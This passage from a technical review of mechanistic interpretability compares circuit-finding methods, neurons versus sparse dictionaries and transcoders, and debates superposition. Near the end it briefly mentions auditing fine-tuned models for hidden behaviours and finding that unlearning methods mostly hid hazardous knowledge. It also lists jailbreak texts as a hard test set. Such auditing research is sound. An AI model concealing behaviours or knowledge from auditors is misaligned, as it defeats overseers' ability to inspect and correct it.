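Results from separate studies are hard to compare because each study uses its own task and score. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*) to fix this. It covers identifying indirect objects, arithmetic and two kinds of multiple-choice question, in four models from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B.

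One part of the benchmark tests methods for finding circuits. Each method produces circuits of many sizes, from 0.1 per cent of the model's connections to all of them. The method's score is the distance between a circuit's faithfulness and 1, averaged over the range of sizes, so 0 is ideal.

| Method | Indirect objects, GPT-2 small | Indirect objects, Llama 3.1 8B | Easy science questions, Llama 3.1 8B |
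|---|---|---|---|
| Random connections | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Edge attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| The same with integrated gradients on the inputs | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| Attribution patching of nodes | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.69 |

Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients on the inputs did best overall. Methods that select connections did far better than methods that select whole nodes. Part of this gap comes from the scoring, which treats including a node as including all its outgoing connections. But the gap is also a reason to trace the connections between components and not just list the important components.

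A method can get a near-perfect score without finding tiny circuits that work. The score would be about 0.02 even if every circuit with fewer than 2 per cent of the connections failed completely, provided every larger one were perfect. The 68 connections that ACDC kept for "greater than" are about 0.2 per cent of the total, so circuits that small barely affect the score.

In *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (November 2025), Arad, Belinkov and colleagues reported a competition on the same benchmark. Averaging the scores of several methods helped, as did discarding connections whose effects changed sign between samples of prompts. The gains were often small, for example from 0.03 to 0.02 on indirect objects in GPT-2 small, where lower is better. On multiple-choice questions about colours in Llama, the method that discarded unstable connections scored 0.45, much worse than the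 0.09 of plain edge attribution patching.

The benchmark's other part tests whether a method can locate a particular quantity, such as the carried 1 in an addition. Researchers write a simple algorithm that uses this quantity. They swap the corresponding units between two prompts and check whether the answer changes as the algorithm predicts. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets.

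| Quantity and model | Trained directions | Plain coordinates | SAE features | Whole vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the correct option, Gemma 2 2B | 77 (93) | 63 (84) | 51 (65) | 44 (77) |
| Country of a city, Gemma 2 2B | 57 (67) | 53 (65) | 49 (56) | 49 (57) |
| The carried 1, Llama 3.1 8B | 54 (65) | 47 (58) | 38 (55) | 35 (45) |

The best method learns new directions using the proposed algorithm as a guide. Choosing among SAE features worked no better than choosing among the vector's plain coordinates, and often worked worse. Swapping the whole vector usually did worst on average, since it replaces everything stored in the vector at once. The low scores for the carried 1 may also mean the model doesn't carry, as Claude 3.5 Haiku apparently doesn't.

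Mueller and colleagues applied the same test to the S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 small, which transmit both the repeated name and its position. Assigning whole heads to one signal or the other separated the signals to some extent, but directions within the heads separated them better. The head therefore isn't quite the right unit, even in this well-known circuit of components.

The results are evidence against using SAEs to find a quantity that the researcher has already defined, which agrees with Google DeepMind's experience. They are less informative about the two-step method, which is meant to find steps that nobody has specified. The circuit part of the benchmark's original comparison included no SAE features, and neither part tested transcoders. The benchmark also counts any coordinate of an internal vector as a neuron, including coordinates of the residual stream, so it doesn't settle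 how SAE features compare with the hidden units of an MLP layer. Arora and colleagues compared those two on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B.

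## Whether the model's own neurons can serve as the features

Training a dictionary takes more compute than any other part of the two-step method, and the dictionary's errors carry over into every graph built from it. Using the model's own MLP neurons as features would require no dictionary training. It would also introduce no reconstruction error, because the contributions of all the neurons in a layer add up exactly to the layer's output.

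If neurons served as the features, the second step, tracing circuits, would hardly change. Like a transcoder feature, a neuron reads the residual stream through fixed weights and writes a fixed vector back to it, so the analyst can still trace edges, prune the graph and test it by intervention. But the graph is only readable if a circuit consists of few neurons and a person can tell what each of them does. Until recently, most researchers thought that neurons met neither condition.

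### The 2025 comparison that favoured dictionaries

Ameisen and colleagues used neurons as a baseline for their dictionaries. They had noticed that a neuron's stronger activations are easier to interpret, so they set every activation below a threshold to zero and tried a range of thresholds. CLTs beat per-layer transcoders on every measure of dictionary quality, and both did much better than neurons at any threshold. To compare graphs, they used the threshold at which neurons scored about as high on automated measures of interpretability as the features of their smallest dictionaries.

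This baseline selects neurons by how strongly they fire rather than how much they affect the answer. Suppose one neuron has an activation of 5 but writes a vector that doesn't affect the answer, while another has an activation of 0.5 and directly promotes the answer. A threshold of 1 keeps the first neuron and deletes the second. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora and colleagues point out that Ameisen and colleagues don't report the simplest control, running the same tracing algorithm on the neurons without thresholding them first.

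### Measuring neurons before the down projection

The original experiments on subject-verb agreement also seemed to show that neurons were a poor choice, but they counted coordinates of a layer's output as neurons. The last step of an MLP layer multiplies the hidden activations *h* by a matrix called the down projection:

*y* = *W*_down *h*

In Llama 3.1 8B, *h* has 14,336 entries per layer, one for each neuron, and *y* has 4,096. The nonlinear function acts on each entry of *h* separately, which is some reason to treat a single neuron as a natural unit. There is no similar reason to treat a coordinate of *y* as one, because, leaving normalisation aside, rotating the coordinates of the residual stream and adjusting the weights to compensate would not change the model's behaviour.

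Each neuron also writes to all the output coordinates. If ten neurons determine whether a verb is singular or plural, their effect is spread over 4,096 coordinates, and an analyst who can only keep or ablate whole coordinates has to keep many of them.

Arora and colleagues repeated the agreement experiments on Llama 3.1 8B with the same integrated-gradients method. At similar scores, circuits of hidden neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits of output coordinates, and the reduction was about the same in Gemma 2 2B. Using hidden neurons removed most of the gap in circuit size between neurons and SAE features, though the SAE circuits were still somewhat smaller.

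### How RelP assigns credit to neurons

A better way of estimating each neuron's effect closed the rest of the gap. Llama's neurons are gated, so each has two sets of input weights. If *g* and *u* are the dot products of the incoming vector with the gate weights and the "up" weights, the neuron's activation is

*h* = *g* × σ(*g*) × *u*

where σ is a function that rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The gradient of this expression changes with *g* and *u*, and the errors from treating it as constant build up over many layers.

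RelP, which Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested on whole MLP outputs, estimates a neuron's effect in the same way as attribution patching, except that it calculates gradients in a simplified model. The simplified model holds σ(*g*), the attention patterns and the normalisation factors fixed at their values on the prompt. The forward run and the final test of the circuit both use the original model.

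The multiplication of *g* by *u* needs one more correction. Suppose *g* is 2 and *u* is 3. Then σ(*g*) is about 0.88 and the activation is about 5.3. Multiplying each input by its gradient gives 5.3 for each, so together they get credit for twice the activation. The error would double again at every MLP layer along the path. RelP therefore halves the gradient at each such multiplication, and the credit adds up to 5.3.

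With RelP, about 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons were enough for nearly perfect circuit faithfulness and completeness on subject-verb agreement. That matches circuits of SAE features, even though those could include error terms. Neurons still outperformed output coordinates when Arora and colleagues selected the circuits without paired prompts, which matters for behaviours that have no obvious contrasting prompt.

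The ablations left the attention heads running, so the 200 neurons aren't the whole mechanism. The experiment shows that few neurons matter for this task, but not how information about the subject reaches the verb. It also compared neurons with SAEs, not with the transcoders or CLTs usually used for attribution graphs.

RelP has less of an advantage on circuits made of whole components. In the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark's tests on Llama 3.1 8B, RelP and plain edge attribution patching both had an average score of 0.08.

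### Edges between neurons, and the Dallas question again

Arora and colleagues find edges by calculating what fraction of a later neuron's activation comes from an earlier one, then multiplying it by the later neuron's effect on the output. If the earlier neuron contributes 1.5 of the later neuron's activation of 3, and the later neuron adds 2 to the output score, the edge has a weight of 1. Counting only direct influence worked better than including influence through other neurons.

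They tested the edges among the 1,000 most important neurons for agreement. Keeping about 100,000 edges gave a faithfulness of over 80 per cent, which was better than the alternatives they tried. But that is too many edges for a person to read, so even a small set of neurons doesn't guarantee a simple diagram.

They also traced how Llama 3.1 8B Instruct answers the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The algorithm found 257 neurons with large effects, and they picked 23 whose automatic descriptions looked meaningful. They sorted these into the same six groups that Lindsey and colleagues had found in Claude 3.5 Haiku with a CLT, including "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". For five of the six groups, changing the activations altered the model's answer in the expected way. Suppressing the Texas group, for example, made the model name other states' capitals. Changing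 the sixth group, "state", did not alter the top answer.

The researchers chose the neurons knowing which groups they hoped to find, and they chose the strength of each intervention, between −4 and 4 times the normal activation. Analysts have the same freedom when they build supernodes from transcoder features. A result from a single neuron is harder to attribute to these choices. One neuron in layer 23, described as responding to "is" in sentences about state capitals, had the largest effect in the "say a capital" group. Changing its activation alone made the model answer with the state instead of the capital on most of 50 questions about different states.

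### Transcoder features that copy neurons

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (October 2026) examines how much transcoders add to the neurons they replace. The researchers compared the features of 13 published transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with the neurons in the same layers. Because a gated neuron's activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative, they treated each sign as a separate unit. They called a transcoder feature a neuron feature if the directions it reads and writes both had a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7 with those of one neuron.

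In the late layers of the Gemma 3 models, neuron features made up 6 to 37 per cent of the dictionary, with larger shares in larger models. But they fired more than ten times as often as other features, so they accounted for 58 to 83 per cent of feature activations. They also made up at least 40 per cent of the late-layer nodes in attribution graphs for all but one of the transcoders. They were much rarer in early layers.

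An analyst who has trained a transcoder may therefore already be working largely with neurons. Earlier researchers traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in one layer. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* reports that transcoder features matching these neurons perform most of the same function. Ablating these features' contributions lowered accuracy on addition from 94.3 to 30.6 per cent.

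Only the remaining features would justify training a dictionary, and many of them depend on the training run. The researchers trained pairs of transcoders for one layer of Gemma 3 4B, varying only the random starting weights within each pair, then counted the features that appeared in both.

| Features in the dictionary | Found in both runs | Of these, neuron features | Share of activations from features found in both |
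|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 7,600 | 29.6% |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 12,600 | 20.4% |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 10,500 | 13.7% |

The largest dictionary had about 30 times as many features as the smallest, but only about twice as many that appeared in both runs. Its 22,000 repeated features are close in number to the layer's own units, which total 20,480 if the positive and negative signs of each unit are counted separately.

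The table also shows that some non-neuron features are stable. In the largest dictionary, they made up over half of the repeated features. The researchers also found that many non-neuron features in TopK transcoders had barely moved from their random starting directions, which suggests that they are partly arbitrary. In a JumpReLU transcoder, however, most of the still-active features had moved a long way. The case against non-neuron features therefore depends partly on how the dictionary was trained.

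The paper also repeated the 2025 comparison. When the researchers kept only the most active neurons on each token, the model's predictions were poor and the reconstruction was worse than always predicting the average, as Ameisen and colleagues would have expected. But after the researchers trained a single linear map to correct the pruned layer's output, the pruned neurons preserved the model's predictions better than transcoders did, although their reconstruction error was much higher. So some of what transcoders reconstruct seems not to affect the model's output. However, part of the neurons' advantage may come from the training objective, because the map was trained partly to preserve the predictions, while ordinary transcoder training rewards only reconstruction.

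### The dispute over superposition

If neurons are usable units, the superposition hypothesis, which led researchers to look for dictionaries, should be re-examined. It predicts that a network with too few neurons will combine unrelated concepts simply because they rarely occur together. Cammarata, who co-wrote *Zoom In*, now argues that the best-known evidence for this was misread.

That evidence included a circuit in the image network InceptionV1, in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. Cammarata and Olah took this to mean the network was storing the car feature in an overlapping direction, from which later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination, and knows of no other published circuit of the right kind.

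Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with newer architectural improvements, keeping the size and training data the same. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, compared with 99 to 100 per cent in the new version. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly interpretable. The smaller ones had more general neurons, such as one for many kinds of car, rather than the more arbitrary mixtures that superposition would predict.

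In Cammarata's view, most of the polysemanticity that remains comes from what the essay calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron that detects one thing comes to detect related things too. One neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only "iy" and "do it yourself" would think them unrelated. This matters for circuit analysis because a family of related meanings can share one useful label, unlike a mix of academic citations, HTTP requests and Korean text.

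The retrained network is good evidence that architecture can cause polysemanticity, but it doesn't show that superposition never happens. Elhage and colleagues produced superposition in toy networks, and those results still stand. It is unclear how much superposition large trained models contain. Results on older image networks also vary. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that in AlexNet, neurons gave less complete and less understandable explanations than principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. That fits Cammarata's claim that some older architectures produce messy neurons, but it is also a reason not to assume that neurons are always the right units.

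Even clean neurons would still interfere with one another in the residual stream. Llama 3.1 8B has about 459,000 neurons writing into 4,096 dimensions, so some connections between neurons will be accidental, as some are between transcoder features.

### How many jobs a neuron has

For language models, Cammarata offers an estimate based on preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, treating each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles". Roughly 90 per cent of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, about 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. In 2023, the median neuron of a one-layer model scored 0 out of 14 on Bricken and colleagues' rubric. The two results come from different models, tools and criteria, so the difference between them doesn't measure how much cleaner neurons are in newer models.

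Even if the 90 per cent figure is right, an analyst will often meet exceptions. If neurons in circuits are typical, a circuit of 23 poles will contain, on average, two or three that don't have one main job, and it has only about a 9 per cent chance of containing none.

The estimate also depends on what counts as one job. A neuron for the *Titanic* responds weakly to stories of other voyages and to steam engines. An analyst who looks only at strong activations will find one job, but including the weak ones could raise the count to several. Cammarata acknowledges this and treats the figure as a rough guide. Automatic tools can also count too many jobs. One tool listed unrelated jobs for the *Titanic* neuron because it used only earlier text, and the neuron often fires just before the word "boat".

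Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) wrote the companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, at Goodfire, where Cammarata works. For each of many texts that activate a neuron, they trace which earlier neurons cause it to fire and which later neurons use its output. They then group the resulting small circuits into modes, so the method doesn't rely on whether the texts look related. A neuron that responds to varied texts but interacts with the same neurons each time has one mode. Most of the neurons they studied had either a single mode or one mode that accounted for nearly all of the neuron's effect.

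Attribution graphs could also help with polysemantic neurons. If a neuron has two modes, the other nodes in the graph may show which one is active on a given prompt.

Tigges and colleagues also had AI agents experiment on neurons and write descriptions of them. Given a description, a language model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. In another test, the researchers ablated a neuron, then filled in its strong activations with values predicted from its description. This repaired 73 per cent of the repairable damage. The agents could also write text that made neurons fire more strongly than any text in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

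The last test is especially convincing because the description had to work on newly written text. The 95 per cent figure is less impressive than it sounds, because most random passages have nothing to do with a neuron's subject and even a vague label would rule them out. Passages on closely related subjects would be a harder test.

### Reading what a neuron writes

A neuron can respond to unrelated texts and still have the same effect in all of them. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) therefore look at what each neuron adds to the residual stream. They did this work in Anthropic's Fellows Program and published it on 23 November.

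To read a neuron's output vector, they use the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. Elie, in *J-space, open models*, describes how it works. Researchers nudge the residual stream at one layer, record how the final layer's vector changes, and average the results over many prompts and positions. This gives a matrix *J* for that layer. For a neuron with output vector *w*, the lens gives each token in the vocabulary the score

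*U J w*

where *U* is the matrix that turns the final vector into logits. The highest-scoring tokens suggest what the neuron typically contributes.

One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct is active on a prompt about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on another about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it pushes the model's output toward "John", but the automatic description of its activating texts doesn't mention the name. The neuron's activation is negative in this example, so it contributes the opposite of its output vector. An analyst who read the vector without checking the sign would get the neuron's effect backwards.

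Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 per cent of the cases they sampled. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model, which would make neurons in different layers easier to compare. They usually had to change many neurons to make the model state a fact wrongly, but these neurons mostly represented concepts related to the fact. Knowledge can therefore be spread across many neurons that are each interpretable on their own.

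The 1 per cent figure is narrower than Cammarata's estimate because it measures only what a neuron adds on one occasion, so a neuron that adds "John" for many different reasons passes the test. That may be enough for the last steps of a circuit, but an analyst still has to trace the neuron's inputs to explain why it fired. The lens also describes a vector by the tokens it makes more likely, so it may miss information that matters mainly to attention heads or to intermediate steps that no obvious word describes.

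### Whether few neurons matter on each token

Tigges and colleagues also ablated the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations on each token, in every layer at once. The model's prediction loss rose by only 2.9 per cent.

The test used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each of its layers contains many small MLPs, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. The experts chosen for each token have 4,096 neurons in total per layer, and the test kept only the 320 with the strongest activations. Each layer also has a shared expert that processes every token, and the test kept all of its neurons.

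inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the measurement on 23 open models, including 17 ordinary ones without experts. For each, the study found how many neurons per token the model had to keep to stay within the same 2.9 per cent rise in loss. Counting the shared expert, Goodfire's test had kept about 18 per cent of the active neurons. Ranking all the neurons together reduced this to 12 per cent.

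In the four families of ordinary models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent. But larger models have so many more neurons that the number needed per token still rose.

| Family | Model sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
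| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

These numbers are consistent with the circuit of 200 neurons, because that circuit only affects the choice between two verb forms, while the loss reflects everything that affects the next token. But they also mean that a complete account of even one token would involve far too many neurons for a person to read, and the problem gets worse as models grow. Analysts will still have to select neurons by their effect on a particular output.

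Choosing a mixture-of-experts model may also have favoured neurons. *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Lee and Wermter, 2026) found that neurons in experts are consistently less polysemantic than those in ordinary MLP layers, and that the difference grows when the router uses a smaller share of the experts. The study by inneratom-ai suggests that a neuron in an expert may look specialised because it receives only the tokens the router sends to that expert. In two models, grouping the same tokens with a simple clustering algorithm made the neurons look almost as selective. inneratom-ai hasn't yet run this check on the model Goodfire used, where the choice of expert depends much less on which token it is. However, Cammarata reports roughly similar results for models with and without experts, and Qwen3-32B has no experts.

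### Which texts the tests should use

A description that works on ordinary text may fail in the situations where researchers most need an explanation. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) argues that Goodfire's conclusions depend on the texts Goodfire used. The post lists harder texts, including random sequences with a rule that the model has to learn from the prompt, strings of nonsense, tokens known to cause strange behaviour, system prompts, and attempts to get around a model's safeguards. It also proposes judging an explanation by whether it predicts the model's behaviour better than just reading the prompt does.

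This is a reason to run tests, not evidence that neurons would fail them. It applies to dictionaries too, perhaps even more strongly. The graph of the scrambled malware request was unreadable because the CLT couldn't reconstruct activations on unusual text. Neurons are part of the model, so they don't have to be reconstructed, but their labels can still be wrong on such text. A neuron labelled from ordinary web pages may do something else on a jailbreak, and its strong activations there may not resemble the ones researchers examined.

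Neurons are also harder to describe when they activate weakly. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their effect when their activation is in the top or bottom 3 per cent of its range, and that descriptions of neurons work best there. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* likewise reports that, in an automated test of interpretability, neurons did about as well as transcoder features on their strongest activations but noticeably worse across the whole range. Removing the weakest activations barely changes the average loss, but an average over ordinary text could hide a large effect on a rare behaviour.

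### What dictionaries still offer

Dictionaries are better than neurons at finding specific concepts. The same paper tested 1,500 two-word phrases. For each phrase, the researchers selected the feature or neuron that best detected it, then checked whether the text that activated the unit most strongly contained the phrase. It did for 75.6 per cent of the dictionary features and for almost none of the neurons. The neurons still scored nearly perfectly on average as detectors, so a unit can predict a concept without representing it. In Gemma 4 26B A4B, a mixture-of-experts model with many more neurons, the neurons matched 20.1 per cent of the phrases.

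A dictionary can also separate meanings that neurons mix. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", three polysemantic neurons in one layer are active, and none is specifically about red. The transcoder for that layer combines two to four neurons at a time into features that do stand for red. This is one small case, but dictionaries were meant to resolve this kind of polysemanticity. The researchers are unsure how far the original model represents such features as separate units. Even if it doesn't, an analyst may find them easier to read than the three neurons.

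Graphs of neurons can also leave more unexplained than graphs of transcoder features. A graph with every neuron has a replacement score of 1 but is too large to read, and the neurons an analyst drops count as errors. When the researchers kept 10 to 100 units per token, the Gemma Scope transcoders had higher replacement scores than neurons, but TopK transcoders didn't. Dictionaries can also be applied to the residual stream and the outputs of attention layers, which have no hidden neurons.

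For an analyst starting a new project, the evidence favours trying neurons first, especially in late layers and for behaviours with a clear next-token answer. A transcoder is worth the extra work if the neurons turn out to mix the concepts that matter, or if the analyst needs to study early layers. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* recommends that anyone who claims an advantage for a dictionary compare it with about 64 of the most active neurons per layer, counting positive and negative signs separately.

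Neurons also suit some practical tasks. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap selected neurons by what activates them and what they write, without further training. The selected neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering models with these neurons worked about as well as steering with trained methods.

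Neurons make it easier to study how fine-tuning changes a model, because a researcher can compare each neuron with the same neuron in the original model, whereas a dictionary may need retraining. Shone and Dunlap report that such comparisons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. They also found that most of the methods they tested for removing hazardous knowledge seemed only to hide it.

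### Decomposing the weights and training sparse models

Dictionaries and neurons both describe a network through its activations. Parameter decomposition starts from the weights. It writes a weight matrix as a sum of simpler matrices:

*W* = *W*_1 + *W*_2 + … + *W*_n

The pieces are trained to add up to the original weights, with as few as possible needed on any one input. Suppose a model uses the same neurons to recall capitals and to continue numbered lists. Each job might still have its own piece of the weights. On a prompt about capitals, an analyst could then delete the piece for lists without changing the answer. The pieces describe the actual weights, so the method avoids one way a transcoder can differ from the model. The analyst still has to check that each piece does a single job, and finding the pieces takes another round of training.

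Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) propose a simpler method, ROTATE, that also uses only the weights. It splits a neuron into several directions. For each direction, it calculates a score for every token in the vocabulary, then rotates the direction until a few tokens have extreme scores and the rest are near zero. ROTATE could help with the minority of neurons that have several roles, but because it relies on the vocabulary, it seems less suited to neurons whose role has no clear connection to particular tokens.

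Researchers can also train a model to be easier to analyse from the start. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI forced most of a model's weights to be zero during training, so that each neuron connects to only a few others. This addresses the problem of having 100,000 edges between 1,000 neurons. However, the model is less capable for a given size, and the researchers found it hard to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable. As with the models whose attention Draye and colleagues made sparse, the circuits describe the new model and not necessarily an existing one.
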